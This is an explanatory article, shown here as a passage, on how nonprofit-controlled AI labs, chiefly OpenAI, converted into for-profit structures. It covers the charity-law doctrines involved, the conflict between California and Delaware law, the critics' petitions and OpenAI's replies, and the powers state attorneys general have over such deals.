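# Converting nonprofit-controlled AI labs into for-profit companies: charity law, attorney-general oversight and the limits of enforcement

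## How does a charity come to control an AI company, and what is a conversion?

Several organizations that develop or study AI began as charities, or as projects inside one, and later moved some or all of their work into companies that can sell shares. In the broad sense, a conversion is any transaction that moves a charity's business, or most of its economic value, into a company with private owners, whether or not the charity keeps control. The largest AI case is OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT. It started as a charity in 2015, put its business into a subsidiary with outside investors in 2019, and in October 2025 traded the charity's claim on that subsidiary's profits for about a quarter of the shares.

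US law requires a charity to use its property for its public purpose. Unlike an ordinary corporate reorganization, a conversion therefore raises the questions of whether the charity got full value for what it gave up and who can object if it didn't.

### A corporation with no owners

A nonprofit corporation can do most of what a business can, including hiring staff, owning patents, signing leases and running a large surplus. But it has no shareholders, and it may not distribute its surplus to the people who run it, or to anyone else, as private gain. Lawyers call this rule the nondistribution constraint, a term that Jones, in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, credits to the legal scholar Henry Hansmann. The rule does not limit how much a charity can earn, and Jones notes that Harvard is tax exempt despite its large profits.

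OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes the lab's Delaware certificate of incorporation of December 8, 2015. The certificate rules out capital stock and "irrevocably" dedicates the corporation's property to its purpose: funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that will benefit the public. If the corporation dissolves, any assets left after its debts are paid must go to another charity or to a government. Under the bylaws of the time, only the sitting directors could elect directors. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, recognized OpenAI as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code in November 2016.

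A charity has no shareholders to vote out or sue directors who squander its assets, so the law relies on attorneys general, the IRS and the courts to oversee it. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, supervises charities on the public's behalf and can investigate them or take them to court. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. The IRS decides whether an organization keeps its tax exemption and can penalize insiders who take too much from it. Courts settle disputes brought by an attorney general or one of the few other parties with a legal right to sue.

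### Why OpenAI chose the form, and why it looked for investors

OpenAI's founders wanted a lab with no obligations to shareholders. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it aimed to build "value for everyone rather than shareholders" and that its funders had committed $1 billion. The nonprofit form probably helped with hiring too. Former employees later told a federal court that control by a charity had been critical to attracting and keeping talent.

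The gifts fell far short of the pledge. OpenAI (2024) later counted $137 million in cash donations, plus computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. One of its early assets was a $10 million loan from Sam Altman, a founding director and now the chief executive, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

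Meanwhile the research got more expensive. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, states that the language model GPT-3 (2020) took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1 (2018). By 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would need on the order of $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A charity can seek gifts, borrow, or earn revenue, but it can't sell shares, and a lab with no product has little else to offer someone with a billion dollars. It also can't pay engineers in stock, as its rivals do. Jones adds that would-be donors began investing in OpenAI's competitors instead, which is plausible, though the essay offers no figures.

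### The capped-profit company of 2019

Charities may own companies, and many do. OpenAI's lawyers cite the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. But Mozilla's company has no outside shareholders, and the purpose of OpenAI's next step was to bring them in.

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" subsidiary (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple, and any excess belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

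A limited partnership has a general partner, who manages it, and limited partners, who supply money and have little say. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) explain in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* that the nonprofit wholly owned the general partner, which also managed a second company further down, in which Microsoft held a minority interest. The nonprofit's board could thus direct the whole group without owning most of it. Investors signed papers warning them that the company might never make a profit and had no duty to try, and that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on matters where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

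The nonprofit also contributed assets to the new subsidiary. OpenAI's lawyers have said that it received a capped stake in return, in addition to its right to the excess, and that an independent valuation commissioned by the board supported the exchange. The subsidiary raised a little over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft. It soon employed most of OpenAI's staff.

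This was already a conversion in the broad sense, since the business had moved into a company with private owners. The charity kept the power to direct the company and a claim on any enormous profits. How much power it had in practice became clearer in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered him a job, and he was back as chief executive before the month ended. Aprill and colleagues found the legal structure painstaking, with "belt and suspenders" protection for the mission, but concluded that Altman, not the board, seemed to have been in charge.

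### The plan to end nonprofit control, and the reversal

By 2024 investors wanted the cap removed. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that year, and according to a Reuters report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure*, it promised the investors it would remove the cap within two years. OpenAI's lawyers later wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it soon. The lawyers had good reason to stress this, but the reported terms of the round support their account.

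On December 27, 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must, under Delaware law, balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit stated in its charter. Unlike a charity, a PBC has owners, may pay them dividends, and has no general duty to dedicate its property to the public.

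Under the December plan, the PBC would "run and control" OpenAI's business. The nonprofit would receive shares at a value that independent advisers judged fair, hire its own staff, and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, describes the result as a typical PBC alongside an entirely separate nonprofit with no explicit link to AI safety. OpenAI objected that the existing structure did not allow the board to directly weigh the interests of the people financing the mission, a restriction the 2019 documents were designed to impose.

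A coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to intervene, and Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, was already suing OpenAI. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would keep control. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), Altman attributed the decision to hearing from civic leaders and to discussions with the two attorneys general.

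OpenAI reversed only the part of its December plan that concerned control, which the attorneys general and the critics had opposed. The same announcement (OpenAI, 2025) confirmed that it would still remove the profit cap, a change that benefited investors. Altman explained that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong companies in the field.

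### What changed in October 2025

OpenAI completed the deal on October 28, 2025, as a recapitalization, in which the company replaced its existing ownership interests with new ones. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, as Taylor (2025) announced on behalf of the board in *Built to benefit everyone*. Both attorneys general had agreed not to oppose the deal, on conditions that California's attorney general set out in a memorandum with the company.

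According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, at closing the Foundation held a 26% stake, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Microsoft has a slightly larger stake than the Foundation but does not control the PBC, because special voting rights let the Foundation alone appoint every director and replace them at any time. At closing, though, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the PBC's board, so largely the same people supervised the company and ran it. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*,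 arguing that the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. That is a little too strong, because the 2023 board did try, though its attempt lasted only days.

Under the old arrangement, once every investor and employee had reached a cap, all further profit belonged to the nonprofit. Based on the ownership percentages at closing, its share of that profit is now about 26 cents on the dollar, or more if the warrant pays out. In return, the nonprofit holds ordinary shares, which are worth money long before anyone has made a hundredfold return. Taylor called this "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Whether it was a good trade depends heavily on how likely one thinks enormous profits were.

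### Three routes out of a charity

People use "conversion" for at least three different transactions, and a good deal of the argument over OpenAI came from mixing them up.

A nonprofit can change its legal form and become a company with shareholders. The same corporation continues, with its contracts and staff, but it stops being a charity. Jones, relying on press reports in late 2024, expected OpenAI to do this and described the charity as shedding its tax-exempt status, but OpenAI's published plans never included such a conversion.

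A nonprofit can also stay a charity and sell its business for cash or shares. OpenAI's first proposal, from December 2024, comes closest to this route, because the nonprofit would have given up control of the business and ended up with stock. AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Updates Restructure Plan* describes the proposal as the nonprofit selling its controlling shares to the for-profit side.

Finally, a nonprofit can keep control and give up economic rights. OpenAI completed this one.

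The company's lawyers told California's attorney general in a letter that the recapitalization was "not a sale or a conversion, or anything of the kind". They argued that if control does not change hands, nobody needs to value the nonprofit's assets as though it had, and the cases of nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s are irrelevant. They have a fair case on control. But they also wrote that the nonprofit would "exchange its current economic interests" for shares, and a charity can accept too little in an exchange whether or not the exchange is called a conversion.

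### Other AI nonprofits

At least three smaller AI nonprofits have moved work into companies.

In 2023, the research nonprofit Ought spun off Elicit, its research-assistant tool, as a public benefit corporation through a simple asset sale. Ought sold the intellectual property after a vote by three directors with no interest in the new company, used an independent valuation, and kept an equity stake (Ought, 2023).

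Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous behavior, worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that houses projects without their own charitable status. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) and had bought its intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm (Apollo Research, 2026). It reserved two board seats for independent directors who may put the mission first. One of those seats is for when the board grows.

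FutureHouse, a charity building AI systems for scientific research, launched a commercial spinout called Edison Scientific in November 2025 and remained a nonprofit. In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, Rodriques and White (2025) argued that payment systems and customer support were a poor use of philanthropic money. They said they would run both organizations for the time being, under controls against self-dealing, but did not state what FutureHouse received in return for the spinout. Edison had raised $70 million by December, according to SiliconANGLE's *Edison Scientific raises $70M to build autonomous AI scientists for research* (2025).

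A mission to benefit the public is not enough to bring a company under these rules. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares the mission statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three companies claim to work for humanity's benefit, but only OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a PBC and was never a charity, so it has no charitable assets to convert and no attorney general has to ask whether a charity received a fair price. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to a fund for public purposes. It set up the fund as a wholly owned limited liability company rather than a 501(c)(3) charity, citing flexibility.

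## What does charity law require when assets move to a for-profit company?

Charity law lets a nonprofit do business with investors, and even put its assets into a company they partly own, but the assets must keep serving the purpose stated in the charity's certificate of incorporation. The charity generally needs a court's permission before it devotes existing assets to something else. The directors who approve the transfer owe loyalty and care to the charity's stated purpose, and private parties must pay full value for whatever they receive. Lawyers broadly agree on the outline of these rules but disagree about how strictly they bind a nonprofit corporation, and OpenAI's lawyers and critics have drawn very different conclusions from them.

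### Assets must serve the stated purpose

A charity can't satisfy the law just by doing good with its money. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California appeals court refused to let a nonprofit that had long run a hospital fund medical clinics. "The issue is not the desirability of the new use," the court wrote. Blackwell, Aguilar, Kohli and colleagues (2025) rely on the case in *Petition for Attorney General Action*, the coalition's request that California investigate and sue OpenAI.

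The more broadly founders write a charity's purpose, the less it restricts how the charity can use its assets. In *Denckla v. Independence Foundation* (Supreme Court of Delaware, 1963), a founder's daughter challenged a family foundation's decision to give about 55% of its assets, roughly $25 million, to a new foundation that her feuding relatives would run. The court upheld the grant because the family foundation's certificate committed the money to the well-being of mankind in general and the new foundation had nearly identical purposes.

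OpenAI's purpose is narrower than that. Its 2015 certificate limited the corporation to AI and said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In April 2020 OpenAI amended the purpose to read "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research, and replaced the reference to open source with a promise to "distribute" the technology. In its April 2025 answer to Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) described the AGI purpose as its one mission since 2015, although the original certificate did not mention AGI.

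### What directors owe the charity

The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the charity's interests ahead of their own. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. Delaware's leading case on both is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which a family foundation sold its large block of Alleghany shares back to the company. All four directors who approved the sale personally owned a lot of Alleghany stock, and Delaware's attorney general sued.

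The state's supreme court declined to ban such deals. A charity's directors may approve a transaction in which they have a personal interest, but if nobody independent has approved it, they must prove in court that the price and their conduct were fair. The Kirby directors met that test. They had not bought an investment bank's opinion on the price, and the court accepted this because they already had good evidence that any other way of selling would bring in less.

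The court added a rule that has no equivalent for ordinary businesses. Because a charity exists for a limited purpose, its directors have a "special duty" to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. An action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals is ultra vires (beyond the corporation's legal powers). Directors can't validly approve such an action even if they have no personal stake in it, but in that case the attorney general has to prove the threat.

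OpenAI's critics often quote this passage, and it is probably their best authority in Delaware. But in the same opinion the court warned that judges may not second-guess the wisdom of decisions that look valid on their face, and the challengers lost in both *Oberly* and *Denckla*.

### Private parties must pay full value

The clearest violation of charity law is giving charitable assets away to insiders. In *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), a California Supreme Court case, a nonprofit corporation dissolved and distributed its real estate to its members, and the attorney general sued to impose a charitable trust on the property. When a charity sells or exchanges assets, the usual standard is fair market value, the price a willing buyer and seller would agree on.

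The *Oberly* court treated any price above the foundation's next best alternative as fair. Alleghany stood to save $26 million in tax by buying back its shares, and the attorney general argued that the foundation should have received part of that saving. The court disagreed because it valued the stock "in the Foundation's hands, not in Alleghany's hands".

That reasoning would help OpenAI, since it suggests that a charity has no automatic claim to the extra value investors see in a deal. But the Kirby foundation had little bargaining power because federal tax law required it to sell its shares. Investors were pressing the OpenAI nonprofit to restructure, but it had no comparable legal duty to trade and could have held out for better terms. The *Oberly* court also recognized that a block of shares large enough to control a company commands a premium, which matters for any plan that gives control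 away.

### When a court may change the purpose

A board that wants to redirect assets to a new purpose normally has to ask a court, and the state attorney general takes part in the case. The main doctrine is cy pres, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". The court first decides whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If it has, the court may approve a new purpose, but it must stay close to the old one.

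A related doctrine, deviation, lets a court relax a founder's instructions about how to run the charity, but not change its purpose. It applies when circumstances the founder didn't foresee have made those instructions an obstacle. If a donor required a school to keep its endowment in railroad bonds, for example, a court could let the school buy other investments, but turning the school into a hospital would change its purpose and require cy pres.

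Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, UCLA specialists in nonprofit law, applied the cy pres test to OpenAI's December 2024 plan in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025). OpenAI's purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity is plainly neither unlawful nor impossible. It isn't "wasteful" either, because that means a charity has more assets than its purpose needs, and OpenAI said it needed more. The remaining ground is "impracticable", which courts rarely apply and have never defined well. They doubted that investors' dislike of nonprofit constraints would qualify, because OpenAI's purpose is to protect humanity, not to win the race to AGI. They also thought that the charitable work planned for the nonprofit was too far from the original purpose to pass the test's second step.

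OpenAI's lawyers never asked a court for cy pres, but their May 15 letter could support an impracticability argument. OpenAI pointed to Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, Google's commitment of $75 billion, and the more than $12 billion that Musk had raised for his AI company, xAI. On this argument, if OpenAI could not compete for capital, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI instead.

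Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, had already used OpenAI's own charter to attack that reasoning. The charter counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI helps others achieve it, and commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first. The letter therefore treated building AGI as one means to the purpose. On that reading, losing ground to rivals would not by itself make the purpose impracticable. But the charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to be effective, which gives the company's worry some basis.

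A charity can argue that cy pres doesn't apply because its purpose isn't changing. In an essay for ProMarket, Chan Loui took this to be OpenAI's position on the December plan. As she read it, the nonprofit would spend its share of the profits on benefiting humanity, so only its activities would change. She found the argument plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but not for one whose main activity was overseeing how a company develops AGI.

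In the December plan's favor, the certificate never mentions control of a company and explicitly lets the nonprofit pursue its purpose by funding research. But that purpose is to "ensure" an outcome for AGI, and a foundation that makes grants for health care and education has little ability to do that. I think the certificate, which is the text a court would start from, better supports the critics' reading of the plan, though a plan for the nonprofit to fund AI safety research would have been much harder to attack.

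### Charitable trust or corporate duty?

Charitable trusts and charitable corporations can do the same work, but different bodies of law govern them. Trustees hold property for a purpose the donor set, under strict rules about what they do with it. A charitable corporation owns its property outright, and its directors have more freedom. The dispute is over whether property given to a nonprofit corporation is nevertheless held in trust.

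In Delaware, the *Denckla* court held that an outright gift to a charitable corporation creates no trust in the technical sense, and that the corporation's certificate and bylaws set the limits on the gift's use. Such a trust arises only if the donor attached express conditions. In *Oberly* the court extended this approach to deals with insiders, reasoning that a founder who chooses a corporation over a trust is choosing "the far more flexible and adaptable principles of corporate law".

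California's courts refer to trusts much more readily. In 1953 the Supreme Court of California reviewed the dissolution of the Los Angeles County Pioneer Society, a charity with about $95,000. The trial court had found that the society was threatening to divert its assets to its members. Blackwell and colleagues quote the Supreme Court's decision as holding that a charity's acceptance of assets "establishes a charitable trust for the declared corporate purposes". They conclude that a trust covers everything the OpenAI nonprofit owned by 2019, including its donations, its research and the organization that produced that research.

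OpenAI's lawyers said that even if a trust existed, nobody had diverted the assets. They also said that Musk's lawsuit had already raised in court whether his donations created an enforceable trust.

The choice between the two theories affects at least three things:

- **Handing over control.** The *Denckla* court assumed that trustees may not give control of trust funds to someone else, but held that this rule did not apply to a corporation's directors. On a strict trust theory, OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have been in trouble from the start.
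- **Deals with insiders.** Trust law comes close to prohibiting them. Corporate law allows them if they are fair or if independent directors approve.
- **Amending the purpose.** Boards of nonprofit corporations have gained wide power in recent decades to redefine their objectives. On a trust theory, assets that a charity received under the old wording stay bound by it, so the 2020 amendment would not have freed OpenAI's earlier research from the open-source clause.

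Trust law and corporate law differ less here than their names suggest, especially on price. The *Oberly* court remarked that even if trust law applied, trustees would only have to show that an insider deal was in the beneficiaries' best interests, which is close to the corporate fairness test. Corporate directors also owe the special duty to the charity's purpose. The trust theory matters most for control and the 2020 amendment.

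### A Delaware corporation based in California

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a corporation is incorporated governs its internal management, so that directors don't face conflicting rules from the states where it operates. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, which has no separate statute for nonprofits. Delaware's general corporation law covers them through a "translator" provision that adapts its rules to corporations without stock (Delaware Litigation, *Chancery Addresses Charitable Nonstock Corporations*, 2012).

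A court would judge OpenAI's directors by *Denckla* and *Oberly* if the doctrine decides every legal question. But if California law applies to the assets, the critics can use that state's trust cases, which are more favorable to them.

Blackwell and colleagues accept that Delaware law governs matters such as bylaws and board meetings, but argue that California law should govern the charitable assets. The doctrine has an exception for cases where another state has a "more significant relationship" to the parties and the transaction. They say California has such a relationship with the assets because the nonprofit has always had its headquarters and built up its charitable assets there.

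OpenAI's lawyers declined to respond, writing that there was no point in debating the issue while the company was cooperating with both attorneys general. This was sensible, since insisting on Delaware law would have antagonized one of the two officials reviewing the deal.

California's attorney general gets the power to investigate from the state's charity statute, not from the doctrine, and the statute covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold property in California. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the state's official news service (Delaware News, 2025). Both attorneys general ended their reviews of OpenAI's recapitalization by agreeing not to oppose it, so the reviews produced no court ruling on which state's law governs the assets.

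### The case against OpenAI, and its reply

The critics published their main arguments between February and April 2025, all about the December 2024 plan. The coalition filed its petition on April 9. The open letter followed on April 17, signed by law professors, Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's lawyers replied on May 15, ten days after the company announced that the nonprofit would keep control. They answered only the petition, and much of their answer was that the plan it attacked no longer existed.

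#### The transfer of 2019

According to the petition, moving the nonprofit's staff, research and computing resources into a company with investors was lawful only because the nonprofit's board kept control of the company. Blackwell and colleagues argue that the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 showed that it lacked that control in practice, and so could no longer protect the charitable assets. They add that profits would reach investors long before they reached the nonprofit, which carried much of the risk.

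OpenAI's lawyers replied that the equity the nonprofit received in exchange was now its main charitable asset, and that nobody had accused the company of diverting it. They said the petition's precedents were different because they involved fraudulent telemarketers and charities that gave property to their own members. They attributed the employees' support for Altman in 2023 to dedication rather than greed. They noted that the board had since added five independent directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline.

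OpenAI has the stronger argument about the legal meaning of diversion, because a charity that exchanges assets for fair value has not given them away. But its defense depends on a 2019 valuation for which the letter gives no figures, although the petitioners had asked for a full accounting. The new directors and policies may improve oversight but still leave open whether the board could win a similar confrontation.

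#### The open-source clause

The petitioners treat the 2020 amendment as a diversion in its own right. OpenAI dropped its commitment to open source shortly after Microsoft's first investment, and Microsoft gained the exclusive ability to offer OpenAI's technology as a commercial service. The petitioners infer that profit drove the change.

OpenAI does not address this in its letter. But the inference is weaker than it looks, because the original promise applied only "when applicable" and OpenAI could plausibly cite safety as its reason. The petitioners themselves acknowledge serious concerns about releasing powerful AI openly. Their better argument doesn't depend on motive. If a trust covered the assets OpenAI had before the amendment, the board could not release them from the old purpose on its own authority.

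#### The loss of nonprofit control

The critics' case was strongest on the directors' duties and who could enforce them. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's directors had to put the mission ahead of profit, and the attorneys general could enforce that duty. The December plan would give the decisions to the PBC's directors, and only shareholders with a substantial stake could sue them for striking the wrong balance between mission and profit. Not for Private Gain argued that, under *Oberly*, a board has no power to threaten its charity's purpose in this way.

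OpenAI's reversal on May 5 removed the most obvious ground for a legal challenge. Its lawyers told California that the nonprofit would appoint and remove the PBC's directors, and that any sale of the company or change to its mission would need the nonprofit's consent.

Several of the open letter's signatories were only partly satisfied. In a May 2025 update, Not for Private Gain (2025) pointed out that a director whom the nonprofit appoints to a PBC still has to balance the mission against profit. If the nonprofit fired directors for favoring profit, their replacements would have the same duty in the same circumstances and might have to make the same choice. The old company's operating agreement avoided this problem by stating that the mission took precedence over any obligation to make money, so they asked the attorneys general to require similar language in the PBC's certificate.

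This is a good argument, and OpenAI's letter does not adequately answer it. The lawyers treat the PBC's balancing duty as an advantage because it makes the company somewhat accountable to investors, and they rely on the nonprofit's power over appointments to keep the company faithful to its mission. That power is considerable, but it is less direct than the authority the nonprofit had as the company's manager. It is also less useful to an attorney general, who supervises the nonprofit's board and not the PBC's.

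### Was the price fair, and was control for sale at all?

These two questions have separate answers, though public debate often merged them. A generous price doesn't justify a deal that defeats the charity's purpose, and a charity can keep control of a company but still accept too little for its share of the profits.

The open letter focuses on control and calls fair market value "not the core question", because no sum could put the nonprofit in a comparable position to influence how AGI develops. It compares the sale to a hypothetical charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. Its legal example is the Milton Hershey School Trust, which tried in 2002 to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop the sale, and the court thought that even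 a premium for control would be inadequate.

The Hershey case helps the critics but is not decisive, because it concerned an actual trust that was governed by another state's law and had unusually close ties to the company. The claim that money can't buy equivalent influence seems right for a leading AI developer, since few comparable stakes are ever for sale, but it is a factual claim and a court would want evidence.

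Two other critics, Chan Loui and Horwitz, wrote that the nonprofit need not remain the parent company if it received fair market value, including compensation for losing control, and enough cash or other liquid assets to operate. They also wanted a board with a majority of members who had no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners, and a program to monitor and report on AI companies.

The petition asked California to halt the restructuring, put a price on the nonprofit's control, and move its assets to independent charities. It sought a valuation of at least $97.4 billion, the amount Musk and other investors had offered for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. So at least some of OpenAI's opponents accepted that control could be given a price.

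OpenAI's lawyers argued that control was not changing hands, and dismissed Musk's bid as a sham meant to disrupt the company's fundraising. The first argument answered the demand for a control premium, but left open what the nonprofit should be paid for giving up its right to profits above the caps. The May update warned that dropping the caps, along with the commitment that AGI would belong to the nonprofit, could move extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors. OpenAI's letter promised the nonprofit a "substantial equity stake" in return, but did not say how large it would be or what the excess profits were worth.

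## What can a state attorney general do about a conversion?

A state attorney general can investigate a charity's conversion, negotiate its terms, and ask a court to block it or repair the harm. The attorney general can also veto some conversions, depending on the kind of charity. In California, a nonprofit hospital needs the attorney general's written consent before it sells its assets to a for-profit company. An AI lab only has to give the attorney general 20 days' notice, and an attorney general who objects has to win a lawsuit to stop the conversion.

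### Why the job falls to the attorney general

A charity has no shareholders to supervise its directors, and its beneficiaries can rarely do so. *Charitable Oversight*, an article by ten charity regulators (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), says that donors often can't check how a charity spent their money, and that directors have no financial stake to make them monitor it closely. It also says that after a donor has died, almost without exception, only an attorney general can enforce the terms of the gift.

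Lawyers call this role *parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country", because the state acts for people who can't protect their own interests. California has also put it into a statute, the *Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act*. A 2026 California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of the same title, written for a bill to amend the act, summarizes the main powers. Section 12598 of the Government Code gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charities' assets. Section 12584 requires the office to keep a register of charities, and section 12586 requires charities to report periodically, under oath, on their assets and how they manage them.

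Delaware's attorney general relies more on case law. The attorney general lost *Oberly v. Kirby*, but the court accepted that he could sue to protect a charity's stated purpose, which for OpenAI is its AGI mission. Section 284 of Delaware's corporation statute also gives the attorney general a harsher power, to ask the Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate cases, to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers.

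### From notice to a decision

An attorney general can open a review after a notice from the charity, a complaint from outsiders, or a news report. Under section 5913 of the California Corporations Code, a charity must notify the attorney general in writing 20 days before it sells, exchanges or otherwise disposes of "all or substantially all of its assets". The charity doesn't have to give notice if the transaction is in the usual course of its activities or if the attorney general waives the requirement.

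OpenAI's recapitalization looks like such an exchange, since the company's lawyers had described the nonprofit's equity in the business as its main charitable asset. But section 5913 refers to "a corporation", while the hospital rules expressly cover charities incorporated in other states. A Delaware charity could therefore argue that the notice rule does not apply to it.

The argument would have gained OpenAI little, because California was already investigating. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation, so it began around the spring of 2024, months before OpenAI published its first plan. In January 2024, Public Citizen (2024) had asked the attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate whether the business had taken control of the nonprofit and, if so, to seek the nonprofit's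 dissolution.

Next, the attorney general gathers evidence. Section 12588 of the Government Code lets California's attorney general require a charity, its directors and outsiders to produce records. Regulators often begin with milder steps, and Atkins and colleagues describe a progression from inquiry letters and informal resolutions to lawsuits. The state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, may also seek an independent appraisal of a charity's assets or other information about the terms of a deal, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026), a review of a proposed ballot measure.

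If the evidence worries the attorney general, he or she usually negotiates with the charity. The charity may change the transaction or promise to do certain things afterwards, and the attorney general may then agree not to oppose it. California recorded its agreement with OpenAI in a memorandum of understanding, and Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection. Neither document is a court ruling that the deal was lawful. If the talks fail, the attorney general must either sue or let the deal close.

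### Consent for a hospital, notice for an AI lab

California law is stricter with hospitals than with AI companies, as critics of OpenAI often pointed out. The legislature added the consent rules for health facilities in 1996, after nonprofit health providers had begun converting into for-profit companies. Those rules take up sections 5914 to 5926 of the California Corporations Code, while the rule for other charities takes up a single section.

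| | Nonprofit health facility (sections 5914 to 5926) | Other charity, such as an AI lab (section 5913) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | Transferring a material amount of assets, or control over them, to a for-profit company | Transferring all or substantially all assets |
| What the charity must do | Notify the attorney general and get written consent | Give 20 days' written notice |
| Deadline for a decision | 90 days, with one possible extension of 45 | None, because no decision is required |
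| Public meeting | At least one, in the facility's county | Not required |
| Cost of the state's experts | The nonprofit pays | No provision |
| If the attorney general objects | The charity may not sign the deal | The attorney general must go to court |

The hospital rules also define control broadly. Replacing board members in a way that shifts voting control counts as a transfer, and so does an unwritten arrangement with the same effect. Under a similar rule for AI labs, OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have needed consent. The change of directors after Sam Altman's return in November 2023 might have needed it too.

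The attorney general can consider anything relevant when deciding on a hospital deal, and the statute lists ten factors, including whether the price is fair market value, whether the parties have manipulated that value downward, whether the charity will use the proceeds consistently with its trust, and whether the deal is in the public interest. Critics of an AI lab's conversion can raise these points in a letter, but section 5913 does not require anyone to answer them.

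California does require the attorney general's advance approval, under section 5813.5, if a charity with assets wants to turn itself directly into a business corporation, but OpenAI never proposed that route. Even a law that requires only notice can be effective if the company badly needs the deal. OpenAI's investors had made their money conditional on a new structure, so even a lawsuit that the state lost could have seriously harmed the company by delaying the deal. Both attorneys general obtained changes without a veto. An attorney general would have much less leverage over a company that could wait, or one that closed its deal before the state had finished asking questions.

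### What a court can order

An attorney general who sues will usually ask first for an injunction to stop the transaction, either while the court considers it or permanently. If the assets have already moved, the court can order their return or require compensation. Under section 5223 of the California Corporations Code, the court can also remove directors of a California charity for fraud, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty.

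The hospital rules make agreements easier to enforce. If a hospital or its buyer breaks a condition of the attorney general's consent, section 5926 entitles the state to specific performance, a court order to keep the promise. The state also recovers its legal fees for each violation it remedies, and section 5919 lets it bill the buyer or seller for monitoring compliance. The attorney general can include similar terms in an agreement with an AI lab, but has to negotiate for them.

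The most drastic remedy is involuntary dissolution, in which a court closes the charity and sends its assets to another one. In its letter, Public Citizen cited sections 6510 and 6511 of the Corporations Code, which it said let the attorney general sue to dissolve a nonprofit. The grounds it gave were failure to carry out the charity's purposes and persistent, pervasive mismanagement. It proposed that investors pay the full value of OpenAI into one or more new foundations for AI ethics and safety.

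The letter did not address the fact that OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and courts generally leave dissolution to a corporation's home state. California could probably still have asked a court to protect the assets, but Delaware's attorney general was better placed to seek dissolution. Dissolution would also have been an odd remedy for people who wanted a charity to control OpenAI, since it would have ended the only nonprofit control there was. It is more useful as a threat to get a charity's board to negotiate.

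### Small offices and borrowed information

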